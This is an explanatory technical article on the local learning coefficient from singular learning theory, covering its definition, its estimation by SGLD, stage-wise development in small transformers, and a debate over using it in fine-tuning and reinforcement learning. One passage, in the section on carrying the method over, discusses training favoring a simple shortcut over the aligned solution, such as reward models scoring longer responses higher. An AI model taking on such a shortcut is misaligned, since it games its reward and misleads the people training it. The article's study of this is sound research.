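# The local learning coefficient in fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning

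## What the local learning coefficient measures and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures the complexity of a trained neural network from the shape of the loss around its parameters. The more nearby parameter settings do almost as well as the trained one, the smaller λ is and the simpler the network is in this sense. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed for models, including neural networks, that violate the assumptions of the classical theorems. AI safety researchers became interested in the LLC because estimates of it change during training when a small network forms new internal structure, sometimes with little visible change in the loss curve.

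In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Post-training follows, and consists of supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The theory behind the local learning coefficient, λ, was developed for conditions like those of pretraining, with data from one fixed source and a fixed likelihood as the loss. In post-training, the data distribution changes and the objective is often not a likelihood. Whether λ is still meaningful there depends on its exact definition and on the assumptions its theorems need.

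### Why neural networks are singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of the parameters w. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular when different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix I is positive definite everywhere. When the parameters move by a small step δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is ½ δᵀIδ to second order. Positive definite therefore means that a step in any direction changes the distribution at this order. A model that fails either condition is singular.

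Neural networks fail both. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the weights going into the unit and halving the weights coming out doesn't change the function the network computes. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, interviewed by Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, says this rescaling is why one can just look at a network and know it is singular. He also considers it the boring part. If every parameter had the same few symmetries, one could factor them out and proceed much as before.

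The interesting redundancy varies across parameter space. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a simple case in which all the outgoing weights of a hidden unit are zero. The unit's incoming weights can then take any values, because its output has no effect on the rest of the network. A network that doesn't use a hidden unit therefore has free directions that a network using it lacks. The best parameters form a curve or surface instead of a single point, and the surface may cross itself. Classical statistics counts all d parameters toward the complexity of every solution, but a useful measure for networks has to count only the constraints that each solution places on the parameters.

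### The volume law

Let L(w) be the population loss, meaning the average over the whole data distribution and not just over a finite sample. Take a local minimum w* and a small ball around it in which no parameter does better. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in that ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ as the exponent with which this volume shrinks:

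V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

Here c is a positive constant, λ is a rational number and m is a positive integer, the multiplicity. When m = 1, the logarithm drops out, and halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, express this in terms of information, with λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

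Four small losses show how the exponent behaves.

- A regular model with d parameters has a loss shaped like a bowl. The region below ε is an ellipsoid whose radii all grow like √ε, so its volume grows like ε^(d/2). Hence λ = d/2 and m = 1, and each parameter costs one half.
- The loss (u+v)² has two parameters, but only their sum matters. The region below ε is a strip along the line u = −v, with a width proportional to √ε and a length that does not depend on ε. So λ = 1/2, the price of one parameter.
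- The loss w⁴ stays below ε for w between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), which gives λ = 1/4. The curvature at the minimum is zero and yet the direction is not free. It costs half as much as an ordinary one.
- The loss a²b² vanishes on both axes. On the square from −1 to 1 the region below ε hugs this cross, and its area is 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε). The logarithmic term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

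For harder losses, a theorem of Hironaka guarantees coordinates u₁, …, u_d in which the loss gap becomes a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the volume element gains a factor |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|. The exponent λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all the coordinate patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it. This gives λ = 1/4 for w⁴ and λ = 1/2 for a²b², where both coordinates attain the minimum and so m = 2. Watanabe works through a tiny neural network whose loss is (ab+c)² + a²b⁴. In the patch that determines λ, the loss is a positive factor times s²t⁴ and the volume element has the factor st², so the candidates are 2/2 and 3/4. So λ is 3/4, half the value of 3/2 for a regular model with three parameters.

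If the volume covers the whole parameter space instead of a ball around one minimum, the exponent is the global learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). It equals the smallest of the local learning coefficients at the optimal parameters.

"Complexity" here is relative to the model and is not the length of the shortest program for the task. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a contrived one-parameter model, f = w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16, because w⁸ barely changes near w = 0, so the lookup table is the simpler solution for this model. They conjecture that real networks are less pathological, because weights behave more like source code than like a dial between two fixed functions. They also prove that a smooth, invertible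 change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged, a guarantee that curvature-based measures lack.

### The free energy formula

The volume exponent matters for learning because of a theorem about Bayesian inference. Suppose a learner has seen n examples. Let L_n(w) be the average negative log-likelihood on those examples and φ(w) the prior. The learner gives each parameter a weight proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)). Summing this weight over a region and taking minus the logarithm gives the region's free energy F, and the Bayesian learner prefers regions where F is low. Watanabe's formula says that for large n

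F = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1),

where w₀ is a best parameter in the region.

A rough argument explains this form. n examples are too few to distinguish parameters whose losses differ by much less than 1/n, so the weight of the region is about exp(−nL_n(w₀)) times the volume V(1/n). By the volume law, −log V(1/n) equals λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant.

The term nL_n(w₀) measures misfit and grows in proportion to the amount of data. The term λ log n penalizes complexity. In a regular model it is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, and in a singular model it is often far smaller. The log log n term slightly lowers the total at minima where several directions are equally degenerate, as at the crossing of a²b². The remainder, which includes the effects of the prior and the constant c, is bounded in probability. *Compressibility Measures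 Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) derives the same two logarithmic terms without a Bayesian learner, as the excess length of a code that first transmits a model to sufficient precision and then the data. Under this interpretation, λ log n is the length of the model's description.

Because misfit grows like n and complexity only like log n, the favored solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose solution A's λ is lower than solution B's by 5, but its loss is higher by 0.01. B overtakes A when 0.01 n exceeds 5 log n, which happens at about 4,200 examples. The posterior puts most of its weight on A before that point and on B afterwards. This switch is called a Bayesian phase transition, and it describes how the posterior changes as n grows, not how an optimizer moves during training. In the same theory, λ also determines how fast generalization error falls with n. Levine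 states that for a model that can represent the truth exactly, the expected error on new data is λ/n to leading order.

The formula rests on assumptions, and post-training tests each of them.

- The examples are independent draws from one distribution. Watanabe's proof needs this to control how far the loss on a sample strays from the population loss.
- The loss is a negative log-likelihood. The volume law needs much less. It holds for any non-negative analytic function, as Urdshals and colleagues state it, so one can attach an exponent λ to a great many objectives. The link from that exponent to a learner's preferences is what requires proof. For a general loss one can still define a Gibbs posterior, proportional to the prior times exp(−nβ × empirical loss), and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) takes up such posteriors beyond the log-likelihood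 case.
- The parameter w* is a local minimum of the population loss. At a saddle point some directions lead downhill, and the volume of parameters with loss below L(w*) + ε does not shrink to zero, so there is no exponent to speak of. The local version of the formula also requires w* to be at least as degenerate as any equally good neighbor.
- The learner is Bayesian. Real networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. Murfet told Filan that carrying predictions from growing samples over to training steps has no rigorous justification so far, and that one makes the prediction and then checks.

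The theory also relies on a technical condition that deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. The condition bounds the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio between the best distribution in the model and a nearby one by a multiple of that ratio's mean. Watanabe notes that it holds if the model can represent the true distribution exactly or if the truth is regular for the model, and that it fails in general otherwise. A language model trained on human text is singular and surely does not contain the true distribution of text. Lau and colleagues say they do not know how reasonable the condition is for real data. Existing proofs therefore do not fully cover even ordinary pretraining.

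### From the formula to an estimate

Nobody can compute the free energy of a large network directly, since it is an integral over millions or billions of dimensions. Sampling gets around this. Introduce an inverse temperature β and consider the density proportional to φ(w) exp(−nβL_n(w)). Where the volume law holds, the integral of exp(−nβ(L(w) − L(w*))) shrinks like (nβ)^(−λ), up to logarithms. Differentiating its logarithm with respect to nβ shows that the average excess loss under this density is λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ recovers λ, which is the estimator:

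λ̂(w*) = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)).

The estimator perturbs the network at random, favoring perturbations that keep the loss low, and multiplies the average increase in loss by nβ. The usual choice is β = 1/log n. Watanabe proved that exactly one value of β makes the average of nL_n equal to the free energy, and that this value approaches 1/log n as n grows. With a million examples, β is about 0.07 and nβ is about 72,000.

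Left alone, a sampler would drift off to other solutions. Lau and colleagues therefore add a quadratic penalty and sample from the density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The estimator replaces the ball in the definition with a localization term of strength γ, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centered on the checkpoint with variance r² = 1/γ in each coordinate. Lau and colleagues show that the sampled average tracks the free energy of this softly bounded region, but they only conjecture that the region's exponent equals λ(w*) for suitable γ.

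The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with a calibrated amount of noise. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Start at the checkpoint w* and compute its loss L_n(w*) on the full dataset.
2. Draw a minibatch, compute its average loss and gradient at the current w, and record the loss.
3. Update w by subtracting (η/2)[nβ ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w − w*)] and adding Gaussian noise of variance η to every coordinate. Here η is the step size.
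4. Repeat the minibatch draw and the update for thousands of steps, which together make one chain.
5. Throw away the early part of the chain, where the loss is still climbing from its starting value, and average the recorded losses over the rest.
6. Subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by nβ.
7. Run further chains from the same checkpoint with fresh noise, average the results, and use their spread as a measure of sampling error.

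All of the sampler's settings affect the estimate, including the product nβ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that a larger nβ keeps the samples closer to the point being measured and reduces a bias of order 1/log(nβ), but increases sampling noise, while too small a value lets the chain cross into another basin.

That bias fades slowly. For the toy loss a²b², with a flat prior over a and b between −1 and 1 and nβ = 72,000, the exact average gives about 0.42, while the true exponent is 0.5.

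If the localization strength γ is too low, the chain may move to a point with lower loss than the checkpoint, which makes the estimate negative. If γ is too high, the penalty outweighs the loss and the samples reflect little besides the Gaussian. On the toy loss u²v², *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) reports erratic values once the localization radius falls to 0.5 or below. For problematic chains, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, reducing the step size and lengthening the chain.

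In their experience, the step size η matters most. If it is too small, the chain never reaches equilibrium and the estimate is too low, and if it is too large, numerical error inflates the estimate or sends the chain to infinity. To check the step size, they compute the probability that an exact sampler would have accepted each step, and aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. A lower average indicates numerical error and means the steps should be smaller. Stopping a chain too early also makes the estimate too low, and the shortfall can be large even when the loss trace is rising only gently.

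### What the estimator returns for a quadratic loss

One case has an exact answer, and it is the best guide to what the estimator does in practice. Suppose the loss near w* is quadratic with curvatures μ₁, …, μ_d, and write τ = nβ and r² = 1/γ. Along direction i the sampling density is Gaussian with variance r²/(1 + τr²μ_i). The average excess loss in that direction is μ_i/2 times this variance. Multiplying by τ and adding up the directions gives

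λ̂ = ½ Σ τr²μ_i / (1 + τr²μ_i),

the form in which Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, write it. A direction with curvature far above 1/(τr²) contributes one half. A flat direction contributes nothing. At exactly 1/(τr²) the contribution is one quarter. The estimator is thus a soft count of constrained directions, and the person running it sets the threshold through β and γ. With a million examples, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, the threshold is about 0.000014.

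If the curvatures fall into two groups, some large and some essentially zero, the count hardly depends on the settings and equals half the rank of the Fisher matrix. If they spread continuously across the threshold, the count changes with β and γ, so two estimates are comparable only at the same settings. When every curvature is far below the threshold, the formula reduces to ½τr² times the sum of the curvatures, which measures average steepness and is no longer a count. The quadratic formula also assigns zero to the loss w⁴, whose true coefficient is 1/4. Anything singular learning theory adds to a study of curvature must come from directions where the loss behaves like this.

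The estimator works well in cases where it can be checked. Deep linear networks, which multiply weight matrices together with no nonlinearity between them, have known learning coefficients, and Lau and colleagues recovered these accurately in randomly generated networks of up to 100 million parameters. They ran chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps and kept the last tenth. In a small ReLU network, Furman and Lau found that SGLD agreed almost exactly with a slower full-gradient sampler on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. Image classifiers and language models have no known true value to compare with, so Lau and colleagues advise comparing estimates between related networks at fixed settings rather than interpreting the absolute numbers. Ji and colleagues found a further problem in a language model with a billion parameters, where standard SGLD draws move each weight by several times its typical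 size.

### What post-training changes

Supervised fine-tuning continues training on prompts paired with good responses, usually a much smaller and narrower collection than the pretraining text. The loss is still the negative log-likelihood of the next token, so that assumption holds. The assumption of a single data distribution is less secure, because the pretraining text also shaped the weights, while the new loss averages only over the demonstrations. The assumption of a local minimum is weaker too, because a checkpoint near a minimum for one dataset need not be near a minimum for the other, and fine-tuning often stops after a few passes through the data.

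Preference optimization starts from comparisons, in which a person or another model marks one of two responses as better. Developers either train a reward model, a network that scores each response, and optimize the language model against that score, or train the language model directly on the pairs. The usual loss is a log-likelihood of the preference label rather than of the text, so the likelihood assumption, as stated for language models, fits less well. If the model can separate all the pairs perfectly, the loss also keeps falling as the score gaps widen, so no finite parameter setting minimizes it.

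In reinforcement learning the model produces its own responses, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is expected reward, not the likelihood of a dataset, so the likelihood assumption fails. Each update also changes the distribution of the next samples, so the assumption of identically distributed samples fails too. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) treats the data as independent trajectories from possibly different policies. It proves, still for a Bayesian learner, a free energy formula in which regret replaces the loss, where regret is the gap between the best achievable expected return and the current one.

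## The evidence from small transformers and pretraining

The evidence for using the LLC to study language models comes largely from one small transformer. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) trained it on ordinary text, estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, and looked for internal changes that coincided with turning points in the estimate. Later work examined the same model head by head and token by token.

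A transformer is a network whose attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. This one has two layers of eight heads each and about 3.4 million parameters, and it lacks the feed-forward layers found in large language models. It trained for 50,000 steps of 100 sequences each, in a single pass over about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. The data distribution and the next-token prediction loss stayed fixed, so the run meets the theory's assumptions about as well as language-model training can.

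Two assumptions still fail. The first is that the examples are independent. The loss averages over every position in a sequence, and the contexts at those positions overlap. Hoogland and colleagues compared this kind of loss with a proper likelihood in a second, smaller transformer and found that both put the checkpoints in the same order. The second assumption is that the checkpoint is a local minimum. Its failure is more serious, because a checkpoint in the middle of training usually isn't one. Estimates are still stable with strong localization, but why is an open problem. Hoogland and colleagues speculate that the sampler effectively measures some other function that is level at the checkpoint.

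Hoogland and colleagues set the sampler's nβ to about 22, far below the usual n/log n, and its localization strength γ to at least 100. At these settings, by the formula for a quadratic loss, a direction needs a curvature of roughly 5 or more to add even 1/4 to the estimate. The estimate rises by only about 58 over the whole run, whereas a regular model with as many parameters would have λ near 1.7 million. So the estimated curve mostly tracks the most tightly constrained directions.

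### Reading stages off the curve

The boundaries between developmental stages are plateaus in the estimated LLC. To find them, Hoogland and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the noisy estimates and compute its slope against the logarithm of the training step. A boundary is a point where the slope crosses zero, or where it comes closest to zero and is within a chosen tolerance. The idea comes from Bayesian phase transitions. If training moves from one solution to another as the posterior does, the estimate should level off while the network is near each solution. The result depends on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of log time and the tolerance, but once these are fixed, the procedure needs no further judgment.

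It gives five stages for the language model.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in test loss | Change in estimated LLC | Matching change in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigram statistics |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences, use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
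| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Not determined |

The last column comes from measurements that don't use the LLC. For LM1, Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's predictions with bigram frequencies, which measure how often each token follows another in the training data. The match was closest around step 900, within 0.3 nats of the best possible score. After that, the model began to use more than the current token. Setting its positional embeddings to zero, which removes information about token positions, made almost no difference before step 900 but hurt performance afterwards. During LM2, the model's loss on common sequences of three and four tokens also fell sharply relative to its loss on ordinary text at the same positions.

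LM3 and LM4 involve the induction circuit, a known mechanism that lets a transformer continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the same text. For example, if "Dursley" is split into several tokens and has appeared once, the model can complete it the next time. A previous-token head in the first layer records which token came before each position, and an induction head in the second layer uses this record to find what followed the current token's earlier occurrence. On synthetic sequences of random tokens, the two relevant first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token over LM3 and LM4. Two second-layer heads developed the attention pattern of induction heads during LM4. Over the same period, the model became much better at predicting the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a standard sign of in-context learning.

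This is decent evidence that the boundaries are not arbitrary, but Hoogland and colleagues identified the stages first and interpreted them afterwards. They chose this architecture because earlier work had already found induction heads in it, so they knew what to look for. The structural changes also don't always line up neatly with the stages. The heads that later form the induction circuit start to work together in LM2, before either shows its characteristic attention pattern. With this many measurements, some will change during almost any long stretch of training, so a stronger test would compare the LLC boundaries with boundaries placed at random. LM5 covers two thirds of the run and improves the loss nearly as much as LM4 does, yet the LLC hardly changes and the researchers found no significant structural change. They call their evidence "suggestive" and claim no causal link between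 the geometry and the structures.

The numbers also don't fit a literal Bayesian reading. Under the free energy formula, the changes listed for LM4 would make a Bayesian learner switch to the later solution after about 100 examples, but the network had seen 850,000 sequences when LM4 began. In LM3 the loss and the estimated LLC both fall, so a Bayesian learner should have preferred the later solution at every sample size.

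Hoogland and colleagues report stages LM1 to LM4 in all five training runs, which differ in initialization and data order, though LM5 splits further in three. A one-layer model also reaches its best bigram score at step 900, but this is its second LLC boundary rather than its first, because the estimate makes an extra, unexplained drop between steps 400 and 900. Someone who saw only the LLC curves could tell that something had changed in both models, but could not tell from the stage number what it was.

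### A transformer that learns regression

The second transformer in the study has about 52,000 parameters and includes feed-forward layers. It learns a synthetic regression task in which each sequence contains up to eight pairs (x, y), where y is a noisy linear function of a four-dimensional x. The coefficients are new in every sequence, so the model must infer them from earlier pairs to predict y well. It trained with a squared-error loss for 500,000 steps on freshly generated data from one fixed distribution.

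The LLC curve again divides training into five stages. By about step 1,000, the model predicts zero regardless of the context, which is the best guess without information about the coefficients. It then learns to use the context, and the estimated LLC rises 149 by step 40,000. Over the next two stages, the estimate falls by 12 and then 44, while the loss improves only slightly. During these two stages, the model gets worse on inputs much larger than those it usually sees. Many weights in its normalization layers, which rescale activations, also shrink to zero, although nothing in the training objective penalizes large weights. The final stage, like LM5, has not been linked to any particular change in the model.

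The shrinking weights may explain why the LLC falls. If a normalization weight is exactly zero, some of the weights after it can change without affecting the model's output, much as the incoming weights of an unused hidden unit can. This argument requires weights of exactly zero, and real ones only come close. Hoogland and colleagues also don't know how much of the fall it explains, so they present it as a conjecture. The Alignment Forum post *measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* reports a similar decline in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, as their heads specialize. The LLC estimate can therefore fall while a model is learning, so a drop during fine-tuning doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost ability.

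In the regression model, ordinary measures of curvature miss three of the four stage boundaries. These measures are the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. But two of the four boundaries are plainly visible in the loss curve, so the LLC's advantage here is mainly in the later part of training, when the loss changes less.

### Single heads and chosen data

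An LLC for the whole network can show when something changes but not where in the network. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) narrows the measurement in two ways. The weight-refined LLC applies the volume law only to the weights v of one component, such as an attention head, and freezes the remaining weights u at their trained values. The data-refined LLC computes the loss on another distribution q′ instead of the training distribution q. When the two are combined, the sampler updates only v and draws its batches from q′.

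Now v must be a local minimum of the loss on q′, and a network trained on q often won't be. Wang and colleagues note that they cannot check this condition even on the training data, and they trust only the ordering of their estimates.

To find out what each of the 16 heads does, they replaced its output with its average over the dataset (mean ablation) and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. They found two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, two induction heads and eleven multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as "prevent … from". The heads' LLC curves start out similar and then separate, and a standard clustering algorithm applied to the curves recovers these types. In the second layer, heads that memorize more multigrams end with a higher LLC, while induction heads, which follow a simple rule, end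 with a low one, as expected if the LLC measures description length.

The clustering is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each layer has only eight curves, the researchers picked the number of clusters by eye, and the usual scores of cluster quality didn't work well on so few curves. But clusters fitted to the original run mostly carry over to three new runs, with a few heads misplaced. At the end of training, two methods that need less compute rank the heads similarly to the LLC. One swaps a head's output for its output on a different text and measures the damage, and the other uses the Hessian trace. The LLC has a clearer advantage in showing how heads change over training, because the peaks in its curves are easier to locate than those in the noisy Hessian trace.

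The data-refined LLC came closer to giving a real prediction. The two induction heads end training with nearly identical LLCs on the training text, but on computer code one has a much higher LLC than the other. This suggested that the head with the higher LLC had specialized in patterns common in code. Wang and colleagues then ablated each head and checked which of the model's predictions got worse. The predictions that depended on the high-LLC head did involve more punctuation and special characters.

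Their largest finding is a circuit that nobody had described before. They suspected that predicting complicated multigrams would require heads in both layers to work together, and that this would displace simpler multigrams the heads had memorized. To test this, they measured LLCs on the predictions of a trained one-layer transformer, which contain only simple patterns. From about LM3 onwards, these LLCs fell below those measured on ordinary text. The first-layer multigram heads had some of the largest relative drops, which was surprising because ablation showed that they predicted multigrams throughout training.

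Three checks with other methods supported the idea that these heads were changing jobs:

- At step 8,500, ablating one of the first-layer heads damaged words such as "transient" and "transformation". By the end of training it mainly damaged the closing of brackets and quotation marks, the same patterns that depend on one particular second-layer head.
- Wang and colleagues then ablated the first-layer multigram heads only as inputs to that second-layer head, leaving their other effects intact. On sentences with nested parentheses the loss rose, starting at about the expected time. On sentences without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training.
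- A weight-based score of how strongly the second-layer multigram heads read from the first-layer ones began to rise in LM4.

This is the strongest evidence that the LLC can help discover changes in a network, because the estimate indicated a change that the researchers then confirmed by intervening on the network. The reorganization continues into LM5, so more happens in that stage than first appeared.

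Hoogland and colleagues found LM3, a period when the LLC of the whole model falls, in every run. Wang and colleagues report that some of their additional runs have no LM3, though the LLCs of the multigram heads always start to decline after LM2. The fall in LM3 may be so shallow that small changes in the run or the settings can remove it.

In an experiment more relevant to fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues measured the LLC of the whole model at the same checkpoints on children's stories, scientific abstracts, several human languages and code. Except for code, the curves look like the original shifted up or down. On some datasets LM3 moved about 1,000 steps earlier, which they attribute mainly to raising nβ from 23 to 30. So the stages are fairly robust to the choice of evaluation data, and a modest change in the sampler can move a boundary as much as a change of dataset does. But the checkpoints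 all came from training on the original distribution, and measuring them on new text is much easier than following a model whose training data change.

### The same stages in susceptibilities

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied the same training run using susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how the loss on one token varies with the overall loss when the sampler perturbs a single head. Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. They computed these for 260,000 tokens and plotted them at four checkpoints using UMAP, a method that represents high-dimensional points in a few dimensions while keeping close neighbors together.

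At step 9,000, tokens that complete a repeated pattern are scattered among the others. By step 17,500 they form a separate band, as one would expect if the induction circuit formed in LM4. The share of these tokens' variance along the second principal component, the direction associated with the circuit, rises from 2.3% to 6.4%, so the shift isn't an artifact of the plot. This is only partly independent confirmation, because the researchers picked the checkpoints to match the LLC stages and estimated the susceptibilities with the same kind of sampling as the LLC. A susceptibility also approximates, up to a constant factor, how fast a head's refined LLC changes when one token becomes slightly more common in the data.

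The plots also contain an unexpected structure. Whitespace tokens that follow other whitespace form what the researchers call a "spacing fin", roughly ordered by the number of preceding spaces, which suggests that the model counts spaces. Nobody has worked out how the counting happens. The fin keeps changing shape during LM5, though the paper lists that stage's main developments as undetermined. All four training runs develop a fin, but its tokens separate from the main body during training in only two. The fin is probably prominent partly because the tokenizer often leaves spaces as separate tokens. Researchers have estimated the LLC itself in the larger Pythia language models, but it is not yet known whether plots like these would be useful in a larger model.

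## Three views on carrying the method into post-training

The experiments on small transformers each used one data distribution and one loss throughout. Researchers disagree about how much of the method still applies when both can change. Some think almost all of it does, others would accept it only where someone has checked each step, and sceptics doubt that the theory explains much even in pretraining.

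### The case for carrying it over

Supporters start from the generality of the volume law, which lets a preference loss or a regret function have its own λ.

Murfet also holds that Bayesian updating describes fine-tuning as well as it describes pretraining. This is natural for a Bayesian learner, whose posterior after pretraining becomes its prior for fine-tuning. But the free energy formula puts the prior into a bounded remainder, which is negligible only when there are enough data. A prior from pretraining is extremely concentrated, and a small fine-tuning set may not outweigh it. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that constant terms like this remainder can be significant when data are scarce.

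Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make the link to AI safety in *You Are What You Eat*. They argue that instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization all work by changing the data that the model effectively trains on, which shapes the internal structure that determines how the model behaves in new situations. Two models can do equally well on the training data and still behave differently elsewhere, so developers can't tell from behavioral tests alone which one they have. Jesse Hoogland makes a similar point in a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. He notes that reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model when the reward comes from an automatic checker of math answers, and is a standard alignment method when the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences.

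Singular learning theory suggests that training can favor a simple shortcut over the aligned solution, even if the data specify the aligned behavior perfectly. If the aligned solution's loss is 0.001 lower than the shortcut's but its λ is 100 higher, a Bayesian learner favors the shortcut until it has about 1.4 million examples. Elliott and colleagues apply this reasoning to reward models, which may learn to score longer responses higher because that rule is simpler than a real account of quality.

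Supporters don't claim to have proved that real training works this way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that most of the theorems concern Bayesian inference, and that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the parameters where the posterior concentrates. They call reinforcement learning a further challenge because the model's actions affect the data it learns from. Hoogland treats Bayesian learning as an idealization whose predictions can be tested on real networks.

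The argument about data shows why a tool of this kind would be valuable, but not that the LLC is that tool. The argument also understates how different reinforcement learning is, because a theorem about likelihoods doesn't automatically apply to expected reward.

### The case for checking each use

The more cautious position is that an LLC estimate in post-training means something only if the theorem covers the objective, the checkpoint is near a suitable minimum, and the sampler works. Nobody has written a manifesto for this position, but it follows from the limits that researchers have stated in recent technical papers, most of them from 2026.

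The reinforcement learning theorem of Elliott and colleagues, in the version of November 2026, shows how much the objective matters. It requires that no possible trajectory earn more than the best expected return from its starting point. This condition holds in a deterministic environment if the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails in a game of chance, where a lucky player can earn more than the best expected return, and Elliott and colleagues say that extending the theorem much further will take new techniques. At a local minimum that isn't a global one, their formula for the posterior also needs a variance condition that has to be verified separately. This is a problem because the intermediate stages of learning are supposed to sit at such minima.

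Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a network by training a product of two thin matrices that is added to the frozen weights. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), from the mathematics department at Imperial College London, shows that the adapter's learning coefficient λ depends on the pretrained network as well as on the low-rank form. λ equals the known value for low-rank regression only under a nondegeneracy condition, so the adapter's rank alone isn't enough to determine it.

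The optimizer needs checking too. According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), there is "little reason to expect" in advance that methods like stochastic gradient descent prefer singular solutions. The paper proves that one noisy form of gradient descent drifts towards them when the learning rate is small and the loss is analytic. Networks with non-analytic activations, such as ReLU, would need a separate theory.

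*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the sampler, SGLD, is not guaranteed to converge when used this way. When the true coefficient is unknown, it can be hard to tell whether a chain has converged, and tuning the settings can take a lot of compute. The paper cites Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), whose *From Global to Local* offers a benchmark for such samplers, so heavy users of the method also regard the sampling as unfinished work.

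Elliott and colleagues trained agents in a gridworld under various discount rates and goal placements. These settings change the regret function but not the set of policies that minimize it, so the researchers could compare all the agents using one fixed regret function. Language-model developers usually can't do this, because they collect preference data to change which solution is best.

This position is the easiest to defend, but it makes the method much less attractive, because a measurement that needs a new theorem and a new calibration for each objective is no longer a general-purpose monitor for post-training.

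### The case against the extension

The best-known criticism is Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), a LessWrong post. Skalse argues that a low learning coefficient needn't mean a simple function, so the theory can't explain why neural networks generalize well. The post's example is a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

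Given the single data point (1, 1), the natural guess is the constant function f(x) = 1. Skalse says x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged. Skalse concludes that the model is biased towards the complicated answer.

The example doesn't quite work as stated. With one data point, a change in θ₁ always changes the prediction, so every exact fit has λ = 1/2. With enough data to fix the whole polynomial, each of the five coefficients adds one half to λ, so both solutions have λ = 5/2. The function x⁴ is favored only by its higher multiplicity, 11 against 7, which affects the much smaller log log n term. The general point is still right, and Lau and colleagues' one-parameter model, in which a random lookup table has a lower λ than the identity function, illustrates it without this flaw.

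In the comments, Murfet largely accepted the criticism. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how models with so many parameters can generalize at all, but it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He saw its value instead in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse agreed that it might help there. The objection therefore counts against using λ to predict how a fine-tuned model will behave in new situations, and much less against using it to detect that something has changed.

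Skalse also objects that the theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where classical learning theory already guarantees good generalization. Dmitry Vaintrob develops this objection in *SLT Is a Thermodynamic Theory of Bayesian Learning* (2025). The theory holds the number of parameters fixed while the amount of data grows, but real networks have so many parameters that, in the worst case, the formula might need exponentially many examples to become accurate. Exact singularities are also fragile, because a small error in how the network approximates its task can turn a flat direction into a slightly curved one, which counts as fully constrained in the infinite-data limit.

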